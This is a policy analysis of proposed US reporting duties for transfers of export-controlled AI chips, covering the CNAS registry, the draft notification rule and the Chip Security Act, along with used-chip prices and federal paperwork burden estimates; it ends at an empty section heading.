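# Compliance costs of AI chip transfer reporting for legitimate buyers and resellers

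## What is an AI chip transfer report, and who would have to file one?

An AI chip transfer report is a notice to a government that an advanced AI chip has changed owner, or that its owner has destroyed or lost it. The United States does not appear to require such notices for chips that stay within its borders, but since 2023 researchers and members of Congress have proposed several schemes that would require chip owners to make some kind of report. The schemes differ widely on who would report and what would trigger a report.

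Most proposals for AI chip transfer reports grew out of US export controls. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, has struggled to find out where chips go after their first sale. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They built that range from a simulation based on press reports and online listings, so the median deserves little weight on its own. They think most smuggling happens after distributors have sold the chips on, beyond the reach of the chip designer's customer checks, and this is more relevant to the used-chip trade than the total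 is.

### AI chips and the firms that handle them

In this report, an AI chip is a data-centre processor built to train or run AI models and powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Examples include Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200. Grunewald and Fist put Nvidia's share of the market at 80 to 95 percent. The controls are based on performance thresholds, so a chip does not become exempt just because it ages. The A100 dates from 2020 and is still controlled, which means a reporting requirement for controlled chips would also cover the second-hand trade.

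A chip passes through several companies before it reaches a user. Nvidia designs the chip and pays a foundry to make it. Server makers such as Supermicro mount the chips in servers, commonly eight to a machine. Distributors sell the servers to resellers, who sell them to users, though the largest users can buy directly from the server maker. Machines that a user retires or replaces enter the secondary market, which is the trade in chips and servers after their first sale to a user.

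Four kinds of lawful organization do much of the buying, holding and selling in the secondary market, and who would have to report depends on who owns the chips at the time. Brokers either buy and resell chips or match sellers with buyers for a fee. A broker that buys a server would have to report the next sale as its owner, but one that only introduces the two sides never owns the chips. Asset disposition firms remove retired equipment, wipe it, and resell, recycle or destroy it. They too may act as owners or on a customer's behalf. Small cloud providers rent out AI chips on a far smaller scale than Amazon, Microsoft or Google. They mainly buy in the secondary market, and later sell there when they replace their machines or go out of business. Universities buy chips for research, keep them for a long time, and sell or scrap them in small lots.

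### The CNAS registry of 2023

Grunewald and Fist proposed an earlier scheme in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It called for a central registry of exported chips, with a report due whenever an owner resold, destroyed or lost a chip. BIS would collect the data through a licence it would normally grant, much as it already collects reports on certain high-performance computers after shipment.

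The registry was a means to an end, namely random inspection. Every two weeks BIS would draw chip numbers from the registry and tell the recorded owners to produce those chips at short notice, for example by posting them to a US commercial office in the region. A standard sampling formula gives the number of inspections:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Here S is the number of controlled chips abroad, N is the smallest number of diverted chips worth catching, and p is the confidence BIS wants. A chip is diverted when it is moved to a place or user not allowed to have it. With a million chips abroad, a diversion of 10,000 and 90 percent confidence, n is 229 inspections. Doing this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year.

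The arithmetic works only if the registry correctly records who has each chip, which is why the paper calls for reports of destruction and loss as well as sales. Its rough guess is that 5 percent of A100s in heavy use fail each year, based on the manufacturer's reliability figure scaled by a ratio from an older supercomputer. If owners scrapped their failed chips without reporting it, then after one year a sample of 229 would include about 11 missing chips, and BIS would have to investigate each one to tell it from a smuggled chip. Unreported resales would cause the same problem, since the inspection notice would go to someone who no longer had the chip.

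The proposal allowed for exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, enough to fill one standard server, from inspections as long as that part of the market stayed small. A foreign university with a single exported server would still have had to report selling it. A university in the United States would have had no obligations, because the registry covered only exported chips.

In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis studied a related idea, a US rule that would require owners to register their chips and report transfers. Registration would record even chips that never change hands, whereas under a transfer rule alone, a chip bought before the rule began would go unrecorded until its owner sold, scrapped or lost it. Registration also creates work for every holder at once, in proportion to how many chips each one owns, while a transfer rule creates work mainly for those who trade.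 A transfer rule would therefore require less reporting from a small cloud provider that keeps 500 chips for five years than from a broker that turns over 500 every month.

### The notification rule of 2025

In their June 2025 paper, Grunewald and Fist proposed a leaner version that they thought BIS could introduce with its existing powers and budget. Appendix B contains draft regulatory text, adapted from a reporting rule that already applies to thermal imaging cameras. This is the most detailed wording available for a chip transfer report.

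The draft would require a report of any change in location or ownership "involving a foreign location or entity" once such changes cover more than 100 items in any three-month period. The owner before the transfer would have to file it. The report would consist of a purchase order, if there is one, and a spreadsheet with a line for each item, giving its serial number, product name, export-control category and whether it has been declared lost; the name, address and telephone number of the new owner and of whoever runs the new location; and the expected start and completion dates of the transaction. It would be due by the end of the month after the transfer, so a seller would have between four weeks and two months to file.

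An ownership change includes gifts and transfers between affiliated companies, and it may include a merger. It excludes loans and leases, so a cloud provider would not have to report renting out computing time. A location change is any move from one street address to another, including a move between two buildings of the same company and, unless BIS exempts it, a temporary trip to a trade show. For an operator with several sites outside the United States, location changes could easily outnumber sales.

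The draft is less clear about how to count items and whether to report destroyed chips. It counts items in export-control category 4A090, which covers computers and assemblies that contain controlled chips; the bare chips have their own category, 3A090. On a literal reading, one server is one item, so a firm could move 100 servers holding 800 chips in a quarter without reporting, although the paper describes the rule throughout as one about chips. Shredding a chip doesn't change its owner or address in any useful sense, and the spreadsheet has a field for lost items but none for destroyed ones, so over time BIS's database would list more and more chips that no longer exist.

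Few of the firms described above would file often under this text. A US broker that sold 150 servers to a buyer in Ireland would have to report the sale, but it would not have to report selling them to a Texas cloud company unless that company counted as a foreign entity. Most universities would never come near the threshold. A mid-sized broker would still have to keep a running count of its foreign sales, because the threshold applies to any three-month period and the broker needs to know whether its next sale would put it over.

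### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, is the proposal nearest to becoming law. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

The Act would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", a term that covers location checks in software, on-site audits, and periodic attestations by a trusted firm that all its chips are accounted for. BIS would have to be notified when the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden destination, or when there is evidence of tampering. The Act would not in itself require a report when a chip changes hands, so a cloud provider in Malaysia could lawfully sell its machines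 to a neighbour without notifying BIS under this clause, as long as the checks kept passing.

It is less settled who must notify. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text at length. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, so this section relies more on the quotations than on the commentary. Under the quoted text, Commerce would have one year to issue a final rule that "includes" the reporting requirement, but the clause does not specify who must report. An earlier draft from August 2025, filed with the House Rules Committee, required anyone who held a BIS licence or other authorisation for the chips to report when there was credible information about where the chips were.

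Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed another version in late June as an addition to the House defence bill. Under that text, Commerce would ask for public comment on which categories of persons the requirement should bind. The final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, whereas the committee's version made one compulsory. Under another clause, nothing in the section directs Commerce to apply its requirements to chips in the United States. The Act would therefore not require BIS to cover domestic sales, though that clause does not prohibit it from doing so, and a neighbouring clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers.

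One power in the Act could affect a purely domestic dealer. Commerce may keep a record of the location and current end user of each covered chip abroad, and it may demand the information it needs to do so. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, classed this power in the committee version as a new mandate on private firms. It did so because the power extends to people who make, sell or transfer AI chips without needing a licence. CBO expected them to have the information readily available. For example, if a US broker sold a server in Ohio and the buyer exported it, BIS could then ask the broker who the buyer was. The broker would have to answer, but would not have had to report anything at the time of the sale.

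The scope of this power would depend on how Commerce used it. A record of current end users goes out of date with every resale, so if Commerce wanted to keep the record current, it would soon ask for reports of each transfer abroad, and the result would look much like the CNAS registry. Commerce could also leave the record empty if it had other priorities. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory.

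By December 2026 the Act's passage depended on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's package of amendments would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the full package could appear within days. On 7 December, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass it. The Act was therefore likely to become law but had not yet done so, and whether Commerce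 must write a reporting rule or only may write one mattered for holders of chips abroad.

### What the law already requires

Exporters of AI chips already have heavier duties than a transfer report. They need a BIS licence for many destinations and buyers, and CBO notes that applicants get no presumption of approval. The licence requirement can also apply after a chip has left the United States, both to a re-export from one foreign country to another and to an in-country transfer, which means a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, also require exporters to keep records of these transactions for five years.

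Sales to China have separate rules. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule under which it considers licences case by case for some chips, most notably Nvidia's H200. The rule limits resale and requires customer checks to confirm who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the chips. These conditions apply to the parties to licensed sales, so a firm that trades used servers between two American cities does not have to meet them.

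No current US rule appears to require a report to BIS, or to any other federal agency, when one American firm resells an AI chip to another and the chip stays in the country. The export rules cover exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so they don't cover a sale from Ohio to Texas. The existing reporting rules that Grunewald and Fist used as models, for thermal cameras and high-performance computers, also concern goods that go abroad. A domestic seller can still be liable under the export rules if it goes ahead with a sale knowing that the buyer means to export the chips illegally. A careful broker therefore already has a reason to ask who the buyer is, but it keeps the answer in its own files.

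A transfer reporting duty would thus require different work from exporters and domestic dealers. An exporter has already gathered most of the facts for a licence application or shipping declaration and would copy them into another form. A domestic dealer may never have dealt with BIS and would first have to find out whether the controls cover its stock.

### The reference duty

The proposals differ so much that a cost estimate needs to assume a single version of the duty. Under the reference duty used here, the seller reports each sale, destruction or loss of a controlled AI chip, at home or abroad, to BIS within 30 days. The report gives the chip's serial number and model, both parties, the delivery site and the date. The buyer confirms the report, and both sides keep records for five years.

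This is an assumption. No legislator or agency has proposed a duty in exactly these terms, and the parts have different origins.

| Element | Reference duty | Nearest source |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The seller; for destruction or loss, the owner | Grunewald and Fist draft: the owner before the transfer |
| Events | Sale, destruction, loss | CNAS registry of 2023 |
| Deadline | 30 days | Grunewald and Fist: "within a month" in the main text, somewhat longer in the draft |
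| Contents | Serial number, model, both parties, delivery site, date | Grunewald and Fist draft, slightly shortened |
| Smallest case | One chip | Departs from the draft's threshold of more than 100 items |
| Domestic sales | Included | Goes beyond both CNAS schemes and the Chip Security Act |
| Buyer's role | Confirms the report | Added here; absent from the draft and from the Act |
| Records | Five years, both sides | Existing export rules |

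For an American dealer, the reference duty is heavier than anything before Congress in December 2026, chiefly because it covers domestic sales and has no exemption threshold (a number of chips below which no report is due). It is lighter than the 2025 draft in that it excludes moves between an owner's own sites, so a cloud provider that shifts servers from one building to another has nothing to file.

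Under the reference duty, each resale requires its own report and confirmation. If a university sells an eight-chip server to an asset disposition firm, which sells it to a broker, which sells it to a small cloud provider, the three sales require three reports and three confirmations, all covering the same eight serial numbers. The disposition firm and the broker are each named in two of the reports, once as buyer and once as seller. If the broker had only introduced the university to the cloud provider for a fee, their direct sale would have required one report and one confirmation, and the broker would have filed nothing.

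## How does the market for used AI chips work, and what do the chips sell for?

Used AI chips are sold mostly through dealers and private quotes, and there is no public record of completed sales. In 2026 sellers asked from about $1,800 to $18,900 for an A100. Quotes for the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, ranged from about $10,000 to $30,000. Much of the variation comes from what the price includes, which may be a bare card or a share of a working server with cables, cooling and a warranty.

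### From retirement to resale

Large cloud companies that replace old machines are the main source of used AI chips, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, an early 2026 guide from the Bitcoin mining company Luxor Technology. Firms closing AI projects and Bitcoin miners leaving the business also sell chips. The main buyers are smaller cloud providers, followed by research institutions and companies that can't afford new machines or can't wait for them.

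An asset disposition firm takes the servers out of their racks and moves them to its own warehouse. Whether it owns the chips or only holds them depends on the contract. If it buys the lot outright, ownership usually passes around the time of collection. If it sells on commission, the cloud company stays the owner until the chips are sold and would have to file the report under the reference duty.

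The firm then wipes the data, most of which is on the servers' drives because a chip's own memory empties when the power goes off. Testing comes next and affects the price. A "used" chip is sold as it came out of the rack, while a "refurbished" one has passed tests and may carry a warranty. Philpot reports that refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than used ones.

*The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), a market review by the reseller Standard Mobile Company, reports that more buyers now ask for logs of a chip's operating hours and temperatures, because training keeps chips near their temperature limits for weeks. The review puts the discount at 10 to 15 percent when a seller cannot say which server model a chip came from.

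Once the lot is graded, the owner or a broker looks for a buyer. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* describes an exchange where a buyer specifies the hardware, dealers reply with firm quotes, and accepting a quote creates a binding trade. The buyer pays, the seller ships the servers, and the buyer inspects them on arrival. Stoa holds the payment until delivery. Nodestream (2026), a dealer that opened a marketplace in August, takes a deposit instead. It also verifies each party's identity and funds, checks whether export controls would block the sale, and traces hardware by serial number. A dealer that does this already has most of the information for a transfer report on file, while a broker who works from emails and spreadsheets may have to track it down.

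The carrier holds the chips in transit but never owns them. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law of nearly every US state, the buyer and seller can largely choose in their contract when ownership passes. If they don't, it passes when the seller completes its part of the delivery, which is handover to the carrier if the seller only has to ship the servers and arrival if it has to deliver them to the buyer's site. If the buyer inspects the servers and rejects them, ownership returns to the seller. So a seller could report a sale promptly under the reference duty and then have to correct the report a week later.

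### What the chips sold for in 2026

Nearly everyone who publishes used-chip prices has a stake in them. Standard Mobile Company and Core 4 Solutions both resell hardware. Core 4's offers include a *240x NVIDIA A100 80GB Liquid OCP Cluster* and a far larger machine, which Tom's Hardware covered in October in *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. Barkr, which published *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), sells valuations to lenders. HOBI, which published *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, is an asset disposition firm that wants owners to bring it their old chips. A dealer gains from low published prices when buying and high ones when selling, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

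The table gives prices per chip. Where the seller quoted a whole system, the figure is the total divided by the number of chips.

| Chip | Price per chip | What the price covers | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | $1,800–2,800 | Card alone | Early 2026 | Standard Mobile Company |
| A100, 40 GB | About $7,800 | Refurbished unit, asking price | Early 2026 | Philpot |
| A100, 40 GB | About $6,200 | Share of complete racks, asking price | October 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
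| A100, 80 GB | $2,800–4,500 | Module alone | Early 2026 | Standard Mobile Company |
| A100, 80 GB | About $10,800 | Share of refurbished servers, networking and warranty, asking price | By April 2026 | Core 4 Solutions |
| A100, 80 GB | About $18,900 | Card, asking price | Early 2026 | Philpot |
| A100, size not given | $10,000–15,000 | Resale, condition not given | April 2026 | Barkr |
| H100 | $10,000–18,000 | Card or module alone | Early 2026 | Standard Mobile Company |
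| H100 | $18,750–22,500 | Share of a used eight-chip server | Early 2026 | Philpot |
| H100 | $15,000–20,000 | Retired unit | By August 2026 | HOBI |
| H100 | $25,000–30,000 | Resale, condition not given | April 2026 | Barkr |
| H200 | $33,850 | Illustrative price | Undated | Stoa |
| B200 | $43,860 | Illustrative price | Undated | Stoa |

For a bare A100, the lower figures look more believable. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) cites a Reddit comment that used 40 GB cards sell for $2,000 to $4,000 on eBay, which is thin evidence but consistent with the lower figures. In September, *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (MPAK, 2026) reported figures from the data firm Silicon Data that put the A100 at about 25 percent of its launch price. Standard Mobile Company lists a new 80 GB chip at $10,000 to $15,000. If that was the launch price, 25 percent of it is $2,500 to $3,750. Barkr gives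 the same $10,000 to $15,000 range for a used A100.

The H100's resale price is harder to estimate. Philpot's figure of $150,000 to $180,000 for a used eight-chip server is probably the most useful, because businesses usually buy the chips in servers of that size. It may be low for late 2026. *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market*, from a company that lends against chips, said used H100 prices were still rising around the middle of the year. MPAK reported that, by Silicon Data's September figures, the H100 had lost less than half of its launch price in four years.

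Newer chips have held their value even better. The B200 was at 158 percent of its launch price about a year after release, according to the same figures. MPAK says this is because Nvidia has almost stopped selling chips separately and now sells complete systems that cost millions of dollars, so buyers who want something smaller have to look for older stock.

### Why quotes for the same chip differ so much

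Packaging explains much of the price differences. Nvidia sells the A100 and H100 as cards that fit many ordinary servers and as modules, called SXM, that need a matching board. A complete server includes the board, processors, memory and cooling, which a buyer of bare modules has to find elsewhere. ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026) roughly estimates that the A100s in the eBay listing were worth only about $24 million of the $59.7 million asking price. That is $2,500 a chip, or $6,200 when each chip's share of everything else is included. Processors and server memory added about $4 million, and the rest covered racks, power supplies, cooling, networking and any seller's margin.

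Memory size also affects price. In Standard Mobile Company's price list, an 80 GB A100 module costs about 1.6 times as much as a 40 GB card. The gap between Core 4's two offers is similar, at about 1.7 times per chip, but the more expensive offer also included newer processors and a one-year warranty.

Price rises over time explain only a small part of the gap between a $4,000 chip and a $12,000 one. Barkr publishes a monthly index of resale prices, based on public listings and its own transaction records. The index adjusts for the mix of chip models on sale, so a month with many H100s doesn't look like a price rise. It rose 18.2 percent, from 100 in July 2024 to a record 118.2 in March 2026. Nearly half of that rise came in the last month, when prices jumped 7.65 percent.

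Some of the gap remains unexplained. Barkr and Standard Mobile Company both published in April 2026, yet Barkr's H100 range starts $7,000 above the top of Standard Mobile Company's. They may have sampled different sellers, or one of them may be wrong. Standard Mobile Company's own numbers are also not fully consistent. It prices eight A100 modules at no more than $36,000 but says a research group can build an eight-chip A100 system for "under $150,000", which would leave most of that budget for the other parts.

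### Why nobody can see the market price

IntuitionLabs, which publishes guides to chip prices, points out that Nvidia has never published a list price for its data-centre chips. Buyers and sellers therefore can't start from a list price, as is usual, when pricing used chips. Most published figures are asking prices, and Philpot warns that private deals can close well below them. Stoa says the price also depends on region, quantity, condition, delivery date, financing and how urgently the buyer needs the chips, so two honest quotes for the same model can differ.

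The rental market gives a sense of how much asking prices can differ from what customers pay. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* (2026) compared listed hourly rates with privately negotiated contracts. In April, the B200 rented for an average of $3.82 an hour in private deals, 27 percent below the listed $5.24. For the newer B300, the discount was 22 percent. These percentages don't apply directly to used chips, because they are for rentals and larger customers negotiate harder. But the cause Compute Desk identifies, that buyers don't know what other buyers paid, seems to apply to used chips as well.

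To show the value of its exchange, Stoa gives an example in which a private sale costs more. For an order of eight new H100 servers, Stoa's top grade, the price per server is $243,400 on the exchange and $262,900 in a private sale, a difference of $19,500, or about 8 percent. Stoa labels the numbers as illustrative, and as an exchange it has an incentive to make private deals look expensive.

The spread is the gap between what buyers pay and what sellers receive for the same chip. It is also different from that 8 percent, and there seems to be no published figure for it for used AI chips. The premium for refurbished H100s is probably the closest substitute, because it is roughly what a dealer can add to the price by testing a chip and giving a warranty. If Philpot's 15 to 25 percentage points refer to a new price of about $30,000, the premium is $4,500 to $7,500 a chip. The dealer's profit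 is smaller, because the premium also has to cover testing, warranty claims, shipping and failed units.

### How large and how liquid the market is

The only dollar estimate specific to used chips comes from Standard Mobile Company, a reseller, which values the chips that AI upgrades displaced in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion but gives no method. The estimate covers chips that became available, some of which may not have sold. At $5,000 to $15,000 each, $4.2 billion would equal 280,000 to 840,000 chips over two years, or 35,000 to 105,000 a quarter. That range is consistent with the company's separate remark that the market absorbs "tens of thousands" of chips a quarter, but the two figures are not independent because both come from the same reseller.

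Nodestream's much larger figure of $25 billion to $40 billion a year covers all spending on AI infrastructure outside the top cloud companies, most of which may not involve used chips. Its trading desk has closed $330 million of hardware deals, but Nodestream also sells new equipment and doesn't say how many years the total covers.

New trading venues suggest that dealers expect growth. Compute Exchange, a marketplace for rented computing capacity, opened a service for used H100s and A100s in July 2026. The company matches buyers' requests with suppliers and helps with shipping. Requests have ranged from hundreds of chips to tens of thousands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), though they may not have led to sales. The company's chief executive, Carmen Li, also founded Silicon Data, so the September resale figures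 come from a firm with close ties to a used-chip marketplace.

Tom's Hardware reported on 28 October that Core 4 was offering 300 racks with 9,600 A100s as a single lot on eBay. If Standard Mobile Company's $4.2 billion figure were right and spread evenly over two years, this lot would be worth nearly 3 percent of a year's supply. Selling it to one buyer would require one transfer report with 9,600 serial numbers, so the number of reports depends far more on the number of deals than on the number of chips. The listed price works out to about $50,000 per eight-chip server, including its share of the racks and networking. In China, where export controls have created a black market, used A100 servers sold for up to $82,000 in June (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*).

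How quickly an owner can sell a chip without cutting its price depends on the chip model and the form in which it is sold. In Barkr's early transaction data, eight-chip servers sold about four times faster than single cards, because data centres buy whole servers and a card is useless without a compatible machine. Barkr also considers the A100 easier to sell quickly than the H100, since more buyers can afford it. It gives no number of days for either.

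Many old chips never reach the market because their owners still earn money from them. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, has signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after the model came out, as Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reported in August. The company had earlier re-rented a batch of H100s at 95 percent of the original price when their first contract ended. Long contracts like these support resale values and keep chips off the market, so fewer are sold than the number of old chips would suggest.

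Demand for used AI chips has been stronger than sceptics expected. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued that each new generation reduces what buyers will pay for the previous one, and that a glut could make prices fall suddenly. Standard Mobile Company expected H100s to drop to 35 to 40 percent of their original list price by the last quarter of 2026. Neither the sudden fall nor the drop to that level had happened by September. A glut may still come when the chips that large cloud companies are buying now reach the secondary market, which Philpot estimates will be around 2028 to 2030.

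### Chips as loan collateral

Cloud providers increasingly borrow against their chips, so resale values also matter to lenders. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take the chips and sell them or rent them out. CoreWeave alone had $18.8 billion of debt secured on chips (McNulty, 2026, *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*). In a $5 billion loan to the AI company xAI, the lenders have the right to take over a cluster of 200,000 chips and rent it out until they get their money back.

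The loan lasts for years, and the lender can only guess what the chips will sell for near the end of it. Barkr describes typical terms of three to five years, with larger repayments at the start so that the debt shrinks faster than the collateral loses value. Some contracts require a new valuation when prices for used chips change.

Whether a lender recovers its money can depend on which resale estimate is right. Suppose a small cloud provider defaults while it owes $110,000 on an eight-chip H100 server. At Standard Mobile Company's lowest price for the SXM module, $12,000, the chips would sell for $96,000 and the lender would lose money. At Barkr's lowest price, $25,000, they would sell for $200,000. Lenders charge more interest because of that uncertainty, and the rate on the xAI loan was as high as 12.5 percent.

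Chips usually sell for less in a forced sale than when the seller can wait, and export controls lower the price further by removing lawful buyers in China. Barkr says many valuations leave this out. Lenders could also recover less if a reporting duty slowed sales or put buyers off. McNulty compares chips with aircraft, which have certified appraisers, a global registry and standard maintenance logs. Chips have almost none of these, and a cluster's value also depends on the engineers who know how to keep it running.

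Loans can also separate the owner of a chip from its user. In another xAI deal, a company set up for the deal buys the chips, partly with $12.5 billion of debt, and leases them to xAI for five years. Under the reference duty, that company would have to report a destroyed chip, although xAI's engineers would be the first to know.

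## What have governments and researchers estimated that such duties cost?

US agencies estimate that the filings most similar to a transfer report take between 3 and 90 minutes of staff time, or roughly $3 to $85 each. These figures are for export paperwork and company ownership reports, because nobody appears to have published an estimate for firms that resell AI chips. The two estimates for AI chips, from CBO and CNAS, mostly cover government spending.

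### CBO's estimate for the Chip Security Act

CBO expected the extra work from the Chip Security Act to require ten full-time employees at BIS. At an average of $240,000 each a year, they would cost $2.4 million in a full year and $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for exporters without licences and write reports to Congress. Those tasks don't include running a database of transfers, so the cost would probably rise if Commerce chose to keep an up-to-date record of who has each chip abroad.

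CBO concluded that costs to private firms would not exceed $214 million a year, because firms would have the information "readily available". That amount is the 2026 threshold in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, which makes CBO flag bills that impose large costs on business. CBO gave no dollar figure for the firms' actual costs.

That threshold is too high to reveal much about the used-chip trade. Standard Mobile Company's estimate of the market implies sales of very roughly 140,000 to 420,000 used chips a year, so compliance could cost $500 to $1,500 per used chip sold and still total less than $214 million.

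CBO's assessment of private costs also leaves out most of what exporters would pay. Because BIS is free to refuse an export licence, CBO does not treat the conditions for getting or keeping one as mandates. If BIS made location checks or on-site audits a licence condition, what exporters spent on them would not count towards the $214 million.

The firms that CBO did count, those that need no licence, would only have to answer Commerce's requests, which is less work than the reference duty. A broker that closes 40 deals a year might get one request or none, whereas the reference duty would require 40 reports from it or from the sellers it buys from. The broker could search its emails for the details of one old sale, but doing so for every deal would take much longer, so CBO's assumption about available information is more likely to hold for occasional requests than for routine reports.

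### The budget for the CNAS registry

The 2023 CNAS paper estimates that a full chip registry programme would cost about $11 million a year, most of it for inspections. A pilot would cost less than $1 million. BIS would use inspectors it already has, and the main expense would be building the registry.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 33 staff at $300,000 each | $9.9 million |
| Cameras and scanners | $0.12 million |
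| 100 spare chips, replaced every five years | $0.8 million |
| 500 inspections at $200 each | $0.1 million |
| Total | $10.92 million |

The $200 covers the postage and staff time for one inspection. CNAS itemises only $150 of it: $50 to ship the chip, $50 to ship a replacement and $50 for staff. Return postage may account for the other $50. Most of the budget is fixed, because the government would have to pay one person in each of 30 offices abroad regardless of how many chips arrived. With 500 inspections a year, the programme would cost nearly $22,000 per inspection.

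CNAS designed the programme to handle up to 30,000 inspections a year and put its cost at $10 million to $12 million. That range covers the capacity for 30,000 inspections but not the cost of carrying them all out. At $200 each, they would add $6 million and bring the total to $16.8 million. The paper also compares its budget with a newer BIS programme on communications technology, which expected to spend $37.6 million on 114 new posts. At the same cost per post, the 33 people in the CNAS plan would cost $10.9 million. The comparison supports the staffing cost but doesn't show whether 33 people would be enough.

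The government would pay nearly all of this and would own the spare chips it lent to owners during inspections. Owners would have to remove the chip being inspected from its server and fit the replacement. CNAS expects this to cause little disruption, since inspectors would call in one chip in 2,000 each year and large data centres already replace 10 to 100 times as many because of hardware failures. The budget does not include the time owners would spend reporting sold, lost or destroyed chips. The reference duty consists entirely of those reports, so the $11 million can't be used to estimate what the duty would cost a broker.

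### How agencies count the cost of a form

Estimates of the filer's own time come mostly from the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995. Under this law, a federal agency that wants to collect information from the public has to estimate the work involved and get approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Without a valid approval number, the agency can't penalise anyone for ignoring the form. The estimate is a simple product:

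burden hours per year = respondents × reports per respondent × hours per report

BIS's *Entity List and Unverified List Requests* (2026), for example, estimates that parties seeking to change or end their listing on two BIS restricted-party lists will file 20 requests a year. At 15 hours each, the total is 300 burden hours a year. BIS had already invited comments for 60 days and then allowed another 30, so firms that thought 15 hours was too low had two chances to object.

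The same notices include a line for annual cost, which is easy to misread because it normally covers spending on things like equipment and outside services, while staff time appears only as hours. For example, a BIS notice in the Federal Register covers letters of assurance, in which a foreign recipient of US technology promises not to pass it to nationals of certain countries. BIS expected 5,002 respondents to spend 8,945 hours on these letters and put the annual cost to the public at zero. At $57 an hour, those hours would be worth about $510,000.

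Letters of assurance are also a rough guide to how long the buyer's part of the reference duty would take, because the recipient signs something in both cases. BIS estimates that a letter takes 30 minutes to 2 hours. A buyer that only had to match eight serial numbers against a delivery would probably need less time.

### BIS's figures for its own filings

BIS repeats its standard time estimates in most of its rules. In *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a November rule that postponed controls on companies owned by restricted parties, BIS estimated that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes, an electronic export declaration takes 3 minutes, and keeping records for five years takes less than a minute.

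Programme-wide averages vary even more. PRIA, a website that summarises federal notices, reported in *Commerce Seeks OK to Keep Tracking Export Shenanigans* (2026) that one collection for export licensing and enforcement covers about 2.2 million respondents and 97,456 hours. That is an average of 2.6 minutes each, although a single response can take up to 4 hours. Another collection covers licence exceptions, which let a firm export without an individual licence if it meets certain conditions. PRIA's *Commerce Eases Export Rules with Simpler License Exception Reporting* puts the average for reporting and record-keeping under these exceptions at 1.355 hours per response, about 30 times as long. The second average is probably more relevant to a small dealer, who would have to work out what the conditions mean before filling in anything.

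The closest precedent for a transfer report is BIS's post-shipment report on high-performance computers, which CNAS used as its model. The requirement is still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An exporter that sends a sufficiently powerful computer to certain countries must report it by the end of the following month. A rule in the Federal Register (1998) estimated 15 minutes per report. In 2004, when BIS was replacing the written report with an electronic form, it still used that estimate and expected only five exporters to spend a combined six hours a year on reporting, which implies about 24 reports.

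Fifteen minutes is plausible for an exporter that has just shipped a computer and has the paperwork at hand, but the estimate has had little testing. Five large exporters had no strong reason to dispute a figure that came to about an hour a year each, and BIS may have carried it over from 1998. A university that sells one server in five years would need more than 15 minutes, because it would first have to find the right form.

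BIS's estimates for recent rules suggest that it often counts very little beyond the time to fill in the form. PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) reported that when BIS removed three chip factories in China from a list of trusted buyers in 2025, it expected 1,000 more licence applications a year and 495 more burden hours. That is 29.7 minutes per application, which leaves no time for a supplier to learn that the rule had changed or to collect documents from the factory. The Paperwork Reduction Act's broader definition of burden includes reading instructions, training staff and searching for data.

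The estimate for the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China was even lower. According to PRIA's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, BIS expected the rule to add about 100 applications and 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. That is hardly enough time for the certifications and customer checks the rule requires of applicants, though the figure may be net of savings elsewhere.

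BIS's burden estimates are not always low. A 2026 rule extended a deadline for chip designers seeking approved status, which makes it easier for foundries to ship the designers' chips. PRIA's *More Time for Techies* reported that BIS expected 20 more approved designers and 385 more burden hours, or about 19 hours per designer. The same rule added 100 export declarations at 3 minutes each. Whether a transfer report would be more like the declaration or the approval process for a chip reseller depends on how much the reseller has to find out about the buyer.

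### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

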